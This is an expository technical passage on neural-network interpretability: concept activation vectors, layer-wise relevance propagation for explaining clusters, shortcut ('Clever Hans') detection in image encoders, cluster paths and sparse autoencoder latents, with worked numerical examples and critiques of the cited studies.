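The network's predicted survival curves depend on the representation only through $w\cdot\phi(x)$, so a cluster's average risk score exceeds the overall average by exactly $w\cdot\mu$. If $\mu$ is perpendicular to $w$, the cluster has the same average risk score as everyone else, however distinct its patients are.

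Chen trained a network on breast cancer patients from Rotterdam and analysed it on patients from a German study. Patients in two of the three clusters had few affected lymph nodes and long predicted survival, but one cluster contained mostly older women and the other mostly younger ones. A survival model's clusters are therefore not necessarily risk groups.

Chen nevertheless uses survival to choose the number of clusters. A log-rank test compares the observed survival of every pair of clusters, and Chen stops adding clusters when the p-values become large. Chen presents this as a heuristic without a theoretical guarantee. It favours few clusters, because adding clusters leaves fewer patients in each, which raises the p-values even when the differences are real. The result also depends on the clustering algorithm. On SUPPORT, the p-values stayed low up to five clusters with an algorithm designed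 for vectors of length one, but only up to three with a standard Gaussian mixture.

Another weakness is that the cosine ignores how far a patient is from the average. In the earlier thermometer example, where the representation is a single number and the average is 38.0, patients at 38.1 and 39.4 would both score 1 on the fever direction. Chen avoids most of this problem by adding a layer, before training, that scales every representation to length one. Without that layer, the SUPPORT scores were concentrated near −1 and 1, and the tests ranked the features almost identically for all three clusters. An analyst who receives a finished network can't add the layer, but can leave the length of the patient's vector out of the formula and plot the projection onto $\mu$.

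### Digits with survival times

Chen also tried the method on data with a known answer. In Survival MNIST, each handwritten digit has its own average survival time, and the order from shortest to longest is 8, 6, 1, 4, 3, 2, 5, 9, 7, 0. The network received the images and survival times but not the digit labels. Chen then used examples of each digit to compute ten anchor directions.

Images that scored high on a digit's direction often showed other digits with similar survival times. For example, many 1s scored high on the direction for 4. Distinguishing a 4 from a 1 was useful to the network only for predicting survival, so the direction called "4" seems to represent something closer to "fairly short survival". An analyst can compute a direction from any set of examples, even if the network doesn't represent the concept they were chosen to show.

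The directions also reflected how the data was collected. About half of the survival times were censored, meaning that observation stopped before the event, and censoring was more common for digits with long survival times. The digit 5 has a survival time unlike that of any other digit, yet many other digits scored high on its direction. Chen suspects that censoring is the reason. It affected 71% of the 5s and, for most of the other high-scoring digits, more than a third of the examples.

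### Concept activation vectors

*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduces the idea of defining a concept by examples. To find a direction for "striped", Kim and colleagues collect photographs of striped things and a set of random photographs, and record the network's activations for both sets at one layer. They then train a linear classifier to tell the two sets of activations apart. The concept activation vector (CAV) is the vector perpendicular to the classifier's flat boundary (the normal), pointing to the striped side.

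They then measure whether the network's output responds to that direction. If $g_k(h)$ is the output for class $k$, such as zebra, calculated from activations $h$, its sensitivity to a CAV $v$ is

$$S(h) = \nabla g_k(h)\cdot v ,$$

the rate at which the output rises as the activations move along $v$. The TCAV score is the share of zebra photographs with a positive sensitivity. It ignores the size of the effect, so a tiny positive sensitivity counts as much as a large one.

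Kim and colleagues found that stripes mattered for recognising zebras and the colour red for recognising fire engines. For a stricter test, they trained networks on pictures with captions that were more or less reliable, then removed the captions to see which networks had depended on them. The TCAV scores closely matched the results. Fifty people tried to judge from maps of important pixels whether the picture or the caption mattered more to a network. They were right only 52% of the time, barely better than guessing.

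Even an arbitrary set of photographs gives a CAV, so Kim and colleagues repeat the procedure, typically 500 times, with a new random set each time. They then use a t-test to check whether the average TCAV score differs from 0.5. In one layer, this removed a misleading link between dots and zebras.

A meaningless concept can pass the test because its photographs stay the same in every run. Suppose the "concept" is 30 arbitrary photographs, the direction is the difference of means, and the output is a weighted sum of the activations. If the average output for those 30 happens to be one standard error above normal, it will be higher than the average for a fresh random set of 30 in 84% of runs. The TCAV score is 1 in those runs and 0 in the others, so its average over 500 runs is about 0.84, and the concept easily passes. About a third of arbitrary sets have averages at least that far above or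 below normal.

Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Explainability*, describe a version that compares the scores with those of random vectors. If these vectors come from random photographs used in place of the concept's examples, the arbitrary set no longer stands out. Recent work also treats the CAV as having sampling error. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) recommends a modest number of random examples spread over several independent runs, and *α-TCAV* (2026) treats the concept's examples as random too. But redrawing examples does not help if they all come from a biased source, such as a collection in which most striped things are animals on grass.

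The TCAV score is uninformative for the last layer of DeepSurv because the gradient is $w$ for every patient, so the score can only be 0 or 1. $w\cdot v$ is more useful. *Bias Analysis of L2 Speaking Assessment Systems Using Concept Activation Vectors* (2026) uses a similar measure on networks that give a speaker a single score, comparing the concept's direction with the gradient of that score.

### When the two directions disagree

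Chen's anchor directions and Kim and colleagues' CAVs both come from examples, but they can point to quite different places. Take a layer with two units and eight inputs:

| | Activations |
|---|---|
| With the concept | (0, 2), (0, 4), (8, 2), (8, 4) |
| Without the concept | (−4, −1), (−4, 1), (4, −1), (4, 1) |

Within each group, the first unit varies four times as much as the second. The group means are (4, 3) and (0, 0), so their difference is (4, 3). The widest gap between the groups lies between 1 and 2 on the second unit. A classifier that maximises this gap has a horizontal boundary at 1.5, with normal (0, 1). This normal is 53° from the difference of means. The angle would be only 10° if the first unit varied as little as the second.

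Now suppose the network's output is the first unit minus the second. A step of length one along each direction has these effects:

| Direction | Vector of length one | Change in output | What the direction describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | (0.8, 0.6) | +0.2 | Where the concept's examples lie |
| Classifier's normal | (0, 1) | −1 | What best separates them from the rest |
| Gradient of the output | (0.71, −0.71) | +1.41 | What the network responds to |

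The TCAV score is 1 with the difference of means and 0 with the classifier's normal, so an analyst would conclude that the concept raises the output in the first case and lowers it in the second. The difference of means correctly describes the groups, since the average output is 1 with the concept and 0 without it. But it detects the concept poorly. Projecting the eight inputs onto it and cutting halfway between the means puts four of them in the wrong group, while the classifier gets all eight right. The difference of means and the classifier's normal both describe association with the concept. Only the gradient describes what the network uses, and only for small changes.

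*Navigating Neural Space* (2022), by Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues, examines this disagreement in trained image networks and traces it to variation unrelated to the concept. A classifier's boundary turns to reduce the effect of this variation. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026), the classifier's direction keeps turning as the variation becomes more correlated between units, while the difference of means stays fixed. Rescaling a unit has a similar effect. Multiplying its activations by 1,000 shrinks the classifier's weight on it, even though the concept now changes those activations much more.

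Pahde and colleagues compared the two directions by making pairs of images with and without a concept, such as a timestamp on a photograph of a skin lesion, and recording how the activations changed. In all 13 convolutional layers of one network and on three datasets, the difference of means was closer to this change, but the classifier was better at detecting the concept. The test favours the difference of means, because the average change over the pairs is itself a difference of means. In ordinary photographs, the groups with and without the concept also differ in other ways, and the difference of means includes all those differences.

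A second experiment avoids this objection. Pahde and colleagues retrained the networks with a penalty for responding to the timestamp's direction. According to an attribution method, the timestamp accounted for 62% of what one network relied on before retraining. The penalty reduced this share to 26% when the direction was found by the difference of means, but only to between 54% and 60% when it was found by four kinds of classifier. In another network, the share stayed near 30% with every method. The difference of means therefore looks like the better choice for changing a network, though not a reliable one. Steering, which means adding the vector to the activations and running the remaining layers, tests the vector's effect more directly.

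Both methods are still used in 2026. *ConEx* (2026) uses the difference of means because it is more robust to small changes, while the study of speaking tests trains a classifier.

### Mixed concepts and inconsistent layers

A CAV may represent more than its label. Nicolson and colleagues generated images of coloured shapes in which only triangles could be red, and trained a network to recognise striped triangles. Red got a high TCAV score, although the label depended only on stripes and shape. The network correctly classified all 2,374 test images with striped triangles, so they conclude that it probably did not use colour and that the score is misleading. This seems plausible, but perfect accuracy shows only that the network did not need red. Testing the network on red squares, which were missing from the data, would show whether red alone raises the output.

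The same experiments showed that a CAV for red can also mean "not blue" and "not green", because a shape has only one colour. When red and triangles always occurred together, their CAVs became almost identical. *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (2025) proposes adjusting such vectors after training so that they are at right angles. This can help if some examples contain one concept without the other. If none do, the examples give no basis for dividing the shared direction, and new examples would be more informative. *ICON decomposition* (2026) still lists unstable scores and this mixing of correlated concepts among the unsolved problems of CAVs.

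The comparison set also affects what a CAV means. In a network for detecting melanoma, Nicolson and colleagues built CAVs for medical signs such as irregular streaks. With random images for comparison, the classifiers were right only 50% to 65% of the time, where 50% is chance. Using images that experts had labelled as lacking the sign raised this to between 60% and 75%. Classifiers for rulers and dark image corners, which have no medical meaning, reached 80% to 90%. A CAV's accuracy on new images is therefore worth checking before its TCAV score, since a ruler may score higher than a medical sign simply because its CAV is more accurate.

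Results can also depend on the layer. In the network trained on coloured shapes, a cross raised the output for "solid red squares" in one layer and lowered it in the next, although both layers represented crosses clearly. In a network trained on ordinary photographs, at least a quarter of the layers showed an effect in the opposite direction to the majority for 14% of the concept and class pairs tested. The figure for the coloured shapes was 23%.

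Nonlinear layers make some inconsistency between layers almost unavoidable. Adding 1 to a ReLU's input raises its output by 1 if the input was 3, but has no effect if it was −3. The same step in one layer can therefore produce different changes in the next, depending on the starting point. Nicolson and colleagues recommend testing several layers, and *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) notes that the best layer depends on the concept and the network.

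*GCAV* (He, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) instead combines the CAVs from different layers into one global vector, which makes the TCAV scores vary much less. This makes concepts easier to compare, but the agreement between layers is partly a product of the method. If an early layer represents stripes as edges and a later one represents them as part of an animal's coat, the global vector removes information that the separate scores contain.

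## Tracing image clusters back to pixels

A concept activation vector can test only a concept that somebody has already thought of. When nobody knows why a network groups certain photographs, an analyst can instead start from the cluster, score an image's membership in it, and divide that score among the image's pixels.

### From membership to evidence

K-means only reports that a sample is in a cluster, and a yes or no has no size to divide. Kauffmann, Esders and colleagues (2019), in *From Clustering to Cluster Explanations via Neural Networks*, replace it with the evidence for the cluster, which measures how much closer the sample is to this cluster's centre than to any other. For a representation $h$ and centres $m$, the evidence for cluster $c$ is

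$$E_c(h) = \min_{k \neq c}\big( \lVert h - m_k\rVert^2 - \lVert h - m_c\rVert^2 \big) .$$

It is positive inside the cluster, zero on the border and negative outside. Multiplying out the squares cancels $\lVert h\rVert^2$ and leaves, for each rival cluster $k$,

$$2(m_c - m_k)\cdot h + \lVert m_k\rVert^2 - \lVert m_c\rVert^2 .$$

The evidence for one cluster over any single rival is therefore a weighted sum of the hidden units plus a constant, and computing it requires no retraining. Kauffmann and colleagues also soften the minimum so that every rival has some influence. If the differences for two rivals are 3 and 4 and the softening parameter is 1, the nearer rival accounts for 73% of the evidence and the other for 27%.

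Suppose a cluster has its centre at (2, 0), its only rival has its centre at (0, 1), and the sample is at (2, 1). The squared distances are 1 and 4, so the evidence is 3. The formula gives weights of 4 and −2 and a constant of −3, and 8 − 2 − 3 is also 3. How much of it each hidden unit contributed depends on the reference point:

| Reference point | Share of unit 1 | Share of unit 2 | Assigned to no feature |
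|---|---|---|---|
| Midpoint between the centres, (1, 0.5) | 4 | −1 | 0 |
| Nearest point on the border, (1.4, 1.3) | 2.4 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Origin, (0, 0) | 8 | −2 | −3 |

The evidence at the midpoint is zero, so the shares measured from it add up to the full 3, and they are easy to interpret. The sample's first value equals that of its own centre, which counts for membership, while its second value equals that of the rival centre, which counts against. If the shares are measured from the nearest border point instead, the second share is positive, because the shortest way out of the cluster raises the second value as well as lowering the first.

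The origin isn't on the border. The evidence there is −3, which isn't assigned to any feature. Adding 10 to the first value of the sample and of both centres doesn't change the clusters, but the shares from the origin become 48 and −2 and leave −43 unassigned. The shares from the midpoint are still 4 and −1.

### Passing the shares down to the pixels

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) carries such shares, called relevance, from a hidden layer back to the input, one layer at a time. Each unit's relevance goes to the units below it in proportion to what they contributed to its activation. If $a_j$ is the activation of a lower unit and $w_{jk}$ is the weight of its connection to unit $k$, the lower unit receives

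$$R_j = \sum_k \frac{a_j w_{jk}}{\sum_i a_i w_{ik}}\, R_k .$$

Suppose an image has two pixels with brightness $x = (3, 1)$, and the hidden units are $h_1 = \mathrm{relu}(x_1 - x_2)$ and $h_2 = \mathrm{relu}(x_2)$. Their activations are 2 and 1, as in the sample above. Measured from the midpoint, $h_1$ has a relevance of 4, which is divided between the pixels in proportion to their contributions to the unit. Pixel 1 contributed 3 and pixel 2 contributed −1, out of a total of 2, so they receive 6 and −2. $h_2$ has a relevance of −1, which goes entirely to pixel 2. The pixels end up with 6 and −3, which add up to 3, the same total relevance as the hidden units.

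These shares don't predict what happens if a pixel changes. Blacking out pixel 2 raises the evidence from 3 to 9, a change of 6, not the 3 its share suggests. This happens because the calculation compares the hidden layer with the midpoint but the pixels with a black image.

Measuring from the midpoint also causes a problem when a hidden unit is inactive. If $h_1$ were 0, its share would be 4 × (0 − 1) = −4, but no pixel would have activated it, so the rule would have no sensible way to divide the −4. When shares are measured from the origin, an inactive unit always has a share of zero. This also meets a requirement of Kauffmann and colleagues' derivation, that each unit's relevance be roughly proportional to its activation. The drawback of using the origin is that part of the evidence goes to no feature.

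When positive and negative contributions nearly cancel, the rule divides by a number close to zero and the shares become huge. Some variants therefore count only the positive contributions, or give them extra weight. Counting only the positive ones here would give the pixels 4 and −1.

Kauffmann and colleagues tried the method on handwritten digits, using clusters they had fixed to match the ten digits. For a 3, the heatmap marked two empty areas on the left, where extra ink would turn it into an 8. The basic rule can't assign relevance to a pixel whose value is zero, however large its weight, but a variant for pixels can, because it compares each pixel with its darkest or brightest possible value. The method can also show the relevance for each rival cluster separately. For a 0, the comparison with the 1s marked a vertical bar, and the comparison with the 3s marked a stroke at the top.

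Kauffmann and colleagues tested the heatmaps by replacing pixels, in order of relevance, with those of the nearest image on the cluster's border and recording how fast the evidence for cluster membership fell. LRP did better than two methods that use only the gradient at the image, but worse than two slower methods, one of them a form of integrated gradients. Kauffmann and colleagues note that the slower methods have an advantage in this test because they use the same border image as their reference point.

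### Encoders that match images by logos and people

LRP can also explain why a network represents two images as similar. The Clever Hans study by Kauffmann and colleagues, which found that COVID-19 X-rays matched because of their text annotations, used an extension called BiLRP. It measures similarity as the inner product of the two representations, and divides this number among pairs of pixels, one from each image. If $R_i^{(k)}(x)$ is pixel $i$'s share of hidden unit $k$ in image $x$, the share of a pair is

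$$R_{ij} = \sum_k R_i^{(k)}(x)\, R_j^{(k)}(x') .$$

The image (3, 1) has hidden activations 2 and 1, and a second image, (2, 1), has hidden activations 1 and 1, so their similarity is 2 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 3. In the first hidden unit, the pixels' shares are 3 and −1 for the first image and 2 and −1 for the second. In the second unit, pixel 2 has a share of 1 in both images. Multiplying the shares within each unit and adding the results across units gives 6 for the two first pixels, 2 for the two second pixels, and −3 and −2 for the mixed pairs, which add up to 3. For real images, Kauffmann and colleagues combine the pixels into patches and draw lines between the patches that match.

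The study covered four encoders that anyone can download. CLIP learned to match pictures from the internet with their accompanying text, and PubMedCLIP is a version of it adapted to medical scans. SimCLR and Barlow Twins learned without text, by giving two altered crops of the same photograph similar representations. For two images of garbage trucks, the similarity in CLIP came from a text logo in the lower left corner, while in SimCLR and Barlow Twins it came from the truck. For pictures of people with fish, the similarity in all three came from the people and hardly at all from the fish, and in CLIP it came from faces in particular.

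A few striking pairs could be exceptions, so Kauffmann and colleagues also measured the cost. They trained simple classifiers on each encoder's representations to distinguish eight kinds of truck and sixteen kinds of fish. They then tested them on images where the logo or the person no longer helped to predict the answer:

| Encoder | Trucks, original | Trucks, logo added to every image | Fish, original | Fish, only images with people |
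|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 85.0% | 80.5% | 86.5% | 83.8% |
| SimCLR | 74.8% | 74.5% | 82.2% | 78.6% |
| Barlow Twins | 80.2% | 80.2% | 83.1% | 75.6% |
| Same design, trained with labels | 83.8% | 83.2% | 86.2% | 84.2% |

The truck result is easier to interpret because only the logo changed. CLIP lost 4.5 points and the others lost at most 0.6. Fish photographs with people may be harder for other reasons, for example if the fish is smaller or partly hidden. The network trained with labels lost 2 points on them. Barlow Twins lost 5.5 points more than that network, SimCLR 1.6 more and CLIP 0.7 more.

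On the X-rays, a classifier using PubMedCLIP reached 88.6% accuracy, averaged over the two classes. It made no mistakes on images from one large hospital collection, but on a more varied collection it reached only 75.2% and wrongly flagged 10 of the 25 images without COVID-19 (40%). The training data encouraged this failure because the hospital collection contained no COVID-19 cases and supplied 2,552 of the 2,720 negative examples, so the classifier could do well by recognising where an image came from.

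Kauffmann and colleagues argue that such shortcuts come less from the data than from how the encoders learn. A person in the middle of a photograph is enough for an encoder to match two crops of it, and text or a face often helps it match a picture with its caption. This is plausible, but CLIP also learned from different data, so comparing it with the other two doesn't isolate the effect of the training method. PubMedCLIP inherited its reliance on text from CLIP, according to *How overlooked flawed prediction strategies propagate through commonly used machine learning models*, an account from BIFOLD, the researchers' own institute.

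Removing the parts of an early layer that responded most to text brought CLIP's accuracy on trucks with logos back up to 85.0%, and left it at 85.2% on the original images. This is better evidence that text caused the drop in accuracy than the heatmaps are. But the repair would be a bad idea for a task such as reading road signs.

*The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* (2020) had already reported such effects in models that flag unusual images when the later study described its finding as a first for unsupervised learning. Kauffmann and colleagues add a case in which a model detected manufacturing defects by measuring each image's pixel-by-pixel distance from normal ones. Part of that distance came from fine detail unrelated to the defects. When a better resizing method smoothed the images, the share of defects the model missed rose from 4% to 26%.

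### Why averaging heatmaps fails for photographs

BiLRP explains one pair of images at a time, and a cluster of 500 photographs contains 124,750 pairs. A shortcut is to make a heatmap of the evidence for each image and average the heatmaps. This works reasonably well for centred digits, because the empty areas on the left of a 3 cover nearly the same pixels in every image.

The subject's position varies between photographs, so averaging each pixel's contribution across them favours features that stay in place. Suppose a watermark in the same corner of every photograph supplies a tenth of the evidence for a cluster of dogs, and the dogs' ears supply the rest. If each picture is divided into 100 squares and the ears are equally likely to be in any one of them, the watermark's square averages about 11% of the evidence and every other square 0.9%. An analyst would conclude from these averages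 that the watermark is the main reason for the cluster, although the ears matter nine times as much. Averaging is therefore useful for finding logos and borders, but unreliable for judging their importance.

Heatmaps are easier to combine across a cluster of texts than across a cluster of photographs, because a word is recognisable wherever it occurs and an analyst can add up its relevance over the whole cluster. Kauffmann and colleagues also explained clusters of newsgroup messages. In two messages from different mailing lists that were in the same cluster, the heatmaps marked the word "evidence" both times, along with related words such as "court" and "warrant". Photographs aren't divided into words, so researchers have to use a substitute, such as regions, example images or written descriptions.

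### Regions as a substitute for words

Each layer of a convolutional network produces a grid of vectors, one for each location in the image. Kauffmann and colleagues treated each location as a sample and ran k-means with $k = 8$ on the grids of VGG16, an older image classifier. They then used LRP to trace each cluster back to its pixels. On a street scene, the clusters in a middle layer mostly followed edges at particular angles, as well as colours and textures such as those of sky or bushes. In the last convolutional layers, one cluster covered a streetcar, another the traffic signs and lights, and another a small street lamp.

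Each of these clusters groups locations within a single image. Kauffmann and colleagues clustered each image separately, so cluster 3 in one photograph has no connection with cluster 3 in another. To use the clusters as words with the same meaning in every photograph, an analyst would have to pool locations from many photographs before clustering, or match the clusters afterwards.

Xiong, Schnake and colleagues (2026), in *Normalized Relevance Measure as a Unifying Framework*, use the same clusters to follow relevance through several layers. They start with a total relevance of 1 at the output and define the relevance of a route through the network as the product of the shares along it. These shares multiply and add like probabilities, except that they can be negative. In the two-pixel example, $h_1$ has 4/3 of the total and $h_2$ has −1/3. Pixel 1 accounts for 3/2 of the relevance of $h_1$,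 so the route from pixel 1 through $h_1$ has a relevance of 3/2 × 4/3 = 2. The routes from pixel 2 through $h_1$ and $h_2$ have −2/3 and −1/3, so the three routes add up to 1.

The joint relevance of an early cluster and a late one is the sum of the relevance along every route that passes through both. Xiong and colleagues calculated this for VGG16, with eight clusters per layer. For a photograph of two goldfish, one above the other, the strongest cluster pair highlighted the upper fish's body, the third the lower fish's body, and the fifth the upper fish's tail and fins. The second and fourth highlighted the background. For a tench, the two strongest pairs covered the fish's body, and the next three covered grass and the edge of a net. Joint relevance explains the network's score for the correct class, not why an image belongs to a cluster. The background's second-place rank for the goldfish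 also doesn't prove that the classifier needs it.

To check such rankings, they removed clusters from the network and measured the effect on the class score. Suppose the score is 10. Removing cluster A alone lowers it to 6, removing B alone lowers it to 5, and removing both lowers it to 4. The joint contribution is 10 − 6 − 5 + 4 = 3, the part of the score that depends on both. Over 100 random images, joint relevance had a correlation of 0.40 with this measure, compared with 0.34 for the drop from removing both clusters and 0.33 for standard LRP. For single channels, the correlations were 0.53 for joint relevance, 0.04 for the drop from removing both and practically zero for standard LRP. The method is clearly useful for channels, but a correlation of 0.40 accounts for only about 16% of the variation between pairs of clusters.

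### Example images and patches

Another option is to look for what the images in a cluster have in common. *Cluster Paths* (Kroeger and Bindschaedler, 2025) runs k-means separately on several layers and gives each image a path that lists its nearest cluster in each layer. An image with the path 2→5→1 is nearest to cluster 2 in the first of these layers, cluster 5 in the next and cluster 1 in the last.

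They first tested whether the paths expose a known shortcut. In 90% of their training pictures, cats had a red patch and dogs had a blue one. A small network trained on these pictures reached 96.5% accuracy on similar ones, but only 54% after the researchers randomised the colours. Four layers with two, two, two and three clusters allow 24 different paths, but three of them contained 9,997 of 10,000 images:

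| Path | Images | Animals | Patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0→1→1→1 | 4,578 | 4,526 dogs, 52 cats | 4,576 blue |
| 1→0→0→0 | 4,572 | 4,531 cats, 41 dogs | 4,567 red |
| 1→0→0→2 | 847 | 431 dogs, 416 cats | mixed colours |

The 52 cats on the first path are the most informative. Only two images on that path had a patch that wasn't blue, so at least 50 of these cats had blue patches and were grouped with the dogs.

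Kroeger and Bindschaedler also report that the share of images that belong to the most common class on their path fell from 96% to 54% when the colours became random. This adds little, because the drop almost exactly matches the fall in accuracy. The researchers could count the colours only because they had added the patches themselves. Someone would have to notice an unknown shortcut in the images.

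They next trained a network to recognise hair colour in photographs of celebrities, and gave a random forest only the paths. The forest predicted the network's answer correctly for 81% of images when the last layer had five clusters, and for about 90% when it had fifteen. Some of this agreement is expected, because the last layer produces the answer. Using only the earlier layers, the forest was still correct for 78% of images, so the clusters in those layers contain much of the information the network uses.

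The paths were sensitive to position. Moving the photographs by up to 5% of their width and height changed about 19% of the cluster assignments, while accuracy in this test fell only from 100% to 91%. Rotating them by up to 10° without moving them changed about 8%. Kroeger and Bindschaedler treat such changes as an early warning that the network is becoming unreliable. These changes can also mean that clusters partly reflect where a face is in the picture, which makes a purely visual description of the clusters less reliable.

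An adapted version of the method flags images with rare paths as unlike the training data. Across three training sets, it scored an unfamiliar image as more unusual than a familiar one about 97% of the time. The best competing method reached 79% to 96%, depending on the set. This version groups images by six summary statistics for each layer, such as the mean and the maximum, so its success is weak evidence about whether people can interpret the clusters. Kroeger and Bindschaedler also chose the number of clusters using a collection of random images, and one of the seven test sets appears to come from that same collection.

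On the celebrity photographs, one path for grey hair contained mostly men in formal suits. One path for blond hair contained women against warm, earth-coloured backgrounds, including several with brown hair whom the network had wrongly classified as blond. Such groups suggest explanations, but whole photographs can't confirm them. The men have formal suits, sex and hair colour in common, and any of these could have grouped them. Kauffmann and colleagues likewise object to explaining a cluster by its typical members, because these don't show which features made them typical.

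Examining patches of an image narrows down which features matter. Kroeger and Bindschaedler compared their paths with CRAFT, which extracts concepts from a network's activations, ranks them by importance and marks where they occur. For blond hair, the six most important concepts were hair highlights, warm orange hues, dark backgrounds, yellow hues, pink hues and black backgrounds. Both methods thus picked out the colours of the scene, and CRAFT also showed where they were. But the researchers made the comparison by eye, and a patch of orange wall doesn't show whether its colour, its texture or the lighting matters. Recolouring the backgrounds and running the photographs through the network again would test this directly.

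### Descriptions written by a language model

Looking through examples takes too long for a large network. Kroeger and Bindschaedler clustered four layers of a vision transformer, another kind of image classifier, trained on about 1.2 million pictures. The pictures followed 28,712 different paths through the clusters, and studying the 1,000 most common paths would cover only 47% of the pictures.

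They therefore used gpt-4o-mini, a language model that can also read images, to write the labels. They gave it grids of images from paths that were identical except in one layer, and asked it to name, in one to three words, the visual property that best distinguished each grid from the others, without using category names. Labels in the first layer included "Cool blue hues", "Warm red-orange tones" and "Geometric patterns". Those in a later layer included clear skies and cloudy backgrounds.

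Comparing paths that differ in a single layer is useful because it holds the other clusters fixed, but the photographs can still differ in other ways, so a label can describe a property that merely accompanies the one the network uses. The instructions also restrict the labels. They rule out "beaches" for a cluster of beaches, and their examples of suitable properties start with colour. Every grid has to get a label, so even a random collection of pictures would get one.

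Kroeger and Bindschaedler compared the labels with the grids and found that most described the pictures well, although some were as vague as "forms", "shapes" and "light". It is easy for a label to fit the images that produced it. A harder test would be to give someone only the labels and ask them to sort new images from two of the clusters. Random sorting would get half of them right, and labels written for random grids would show how much better than that people can do with meaningless descriptions.

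Even a label that sorts images perfectly shows only an association between the labelled property and the clusters. If warm red-orange tones determine a photograph's cluster, shifting its colours towards blue should move it to a different one. A written description makes such experiments easier to design because it identifies a property that a researcher can try to change.

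## Naming the learned features that group texts

To explain clusters of texts, an analyst needs features that mean the same thing in every text. Word counts meet this condition, but they ignore word order and context, which affect a language model's representations. Researchers therefore use the latents of a sparse autoencoder (SAE).

### From activations to a table

The encoder of an SAE turns a representation $h$ into a longer list $z$, with one number for each latent. The decoder turns $z$ back into an approximation of $h$:

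$$z = \mathrm{TopK}\big(\mathrm{relu}(W_e h + b_e)\big), \qquad \hat h = W_d z + b_d .$$

TopK keeps the $k$ largest values and sets the rest to zero. Training minimises the reconstruction error $\lVert h - \hat h \rVert^2$. Some SAEs replace TopK with a penalty on the sum of the activations, but O'Neill, Wu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* that this penalty also makes the remaining activations too small. They add a second loss term for latents that have stopped firing. It trains these latents to reconstruct the part of $h$ that the active ones missed, which brings many of the inactive latents back into use.

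Each latent $j$ has its own column $d_j$ in the decoder matrix, which is a direction in the latent space. The representation is then a weighted sum of directions plus an error $e$:

$$h = b_d + \sum_j z_j d_j + e .$$

The method assumes that a network uses overlapping directions to represent more features than it has units, and that only a few of these features matter for any one text.

O'Neill and colleagues applied SAEs to more than 420,000 abstracts of astronomy and machine learning papers. An OpenAI embedding model had turned each abstract into a single vector, so the results form a table with one row per abstract and one column per latent. Their smallest main SAE had 3,072 latents, of which 16 were active for each abstract.

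A language model normally produces one vector per token, so the analyst has to combine many vectors for each text. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) record each latent's highest activation anywhere in the text and the share of tokens on which it fires. A latent that fires strongly on one token of a 500-token text has a high maximum but a share of only 0.2%. Analysts can therefore use the maximum to find what a text mentions and the share to find what it is about throughout.

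Here is an invented example with a layer of three units and an SAE with four latents, two of which are active for each text. The latents already have names, but in practice they would only have numbers.

| Text | Representation | Bread | Soup | Instructions | Past events |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bread recipe | (4.8, 1.4, 3) | 5 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Soup recipe | (4.8, −1.4, 3) | 0 | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| History of bread | (4.8, 1.4, −3) | 5 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
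| History of soup | (4.8, −1.4, −3) | 0 | 5 | 0 | 3 |

The decoder directions are (0.96, 0.28, 0) for bread, (0.96, −0.28, 0) for soup, (0, 0, 1) for instructions and (0, 0, −1) for past events. For the bread recipe, the decoder adds 5 × (0.96, 0.28, 0) and 3 × (0, 0, 1), which gives (4.8, 1.4, 3) exactly. The encoder can get the activation for bread by multiplying the second unit's value by 3.57. This gives 5 for the two texts about bread and −5 for the two about soup. ReLU then turns the −5 into 0.

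The earlier joint maps work on this table because it has samples as rows, features as columns and no negative entries. After centring, PCA puts 74% of the table's variance on an axis from bread to soup and 26% on an axis from instructions to past events. The first axis of correspondence analysis also separates the texts by food. The bread recipe is closer to the history of bread (a distance of 4.24) than to the soup recipe (7.07), so an analyst would conclude that the texts cluster by food.

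The representations cluster differently, with the recipes in one cluster and the histories in another. The bread recipe is at a distance of 2.8 from the soup recipe and 6 from the history of bread, and the axis from instructions to past events accounts for 82% of the variance. The table gives the wrong clusters because every pair of latents in it counts as equally different, whereas the network's directions for bread and soup are almost parallel and its directions for instructions and past events are opposite.

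To explain clusters of representations, an analyst therefore needs the directions as well as the table. For clusters $A$ and $B$, the vector between the centres is

$$\bar h_A - \bar h_B = \sum_j (\bar z_{j,A} - \bar z_{j,B})\, d_j + (\bar e_A - \bar e_B) .$$

This is the formula for a linear encoder, with latents in place of input features and an added error term. Between recipes and histories, it attributes 3 units of distance to instructions, 3 to the absence of past events, and none to bread or soup, whose averages are equal in the two clusters. The error term is zero here but can matter in practice. The SAE of Bhalla and colleagues explained 83% to 86% of the variance, depending on the texts. If the unexplained part differs between two clusters, the latents don't account for all of the gap.

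### 814 groups of latents

Large SAEs often split a broad property into many narrow latents, so a list of the latents behind one cluster can be long and repetitive. Bhalla and colleagues group the latents first. They study preference data, in which each prompt has two responses, one chosen as better and one rejected. Training on such data makes a model more likely to give responses like the chosen ones, and they wanted to predict what else the model would learn.

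Their SAE has about 65,000 latents and reads activations from Llama-3.1-8B, an open language model. (The main text places it at layer 24, the appendix at layer 20.) For each pair of latents $g$ and $h$, they recorded on which samples each one fired and calculated the normalised mutual information

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{H_g H_h}} \sum_{a,b} p(a,b) \log \frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)} ,$$

where $a$ and $b$ are 1 if the latent fires and 0 if it doesn't, and $H$ is a latent's entropy, a measure of how unpredictable its firing is. The result is 0 if one latent's firing gives no information about the other's, and 1 if it settles the matter. They linked the one percent of pairs with the highest values and ran Leiden community detection, an algorithm that looks for groups with many links inside them and few between them. After they dropped groups of fewer than four latents, 814 remained.

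The one percent cut-off is relative, so it would produce about 21 million links among 65,000 latents whether or not the latents were closely related. The number of groups is therefore weak evidence of how many topics the model represents.

Bhalla and colleagues then used the groups to examine 259,842 pairs of responses from Dolci, a public preference dataset:

1. For each pair, add up how often the latents of each group fire in the two responses together. This gives a profile of 814 numbers.
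2. Run k-means on the directions of these profiles, leaving out the 5% of pairs with the least activity. The result is 512 clusters of pairs with similar content.
3. For each pair and each group, count the latents that fire on more than 1% of the tokens in the chosen response only, subtract those that do so in the rejected response only, and divide by the size of the group.
4. Compare the average of this score inside a cluster with its average over the other pairs.

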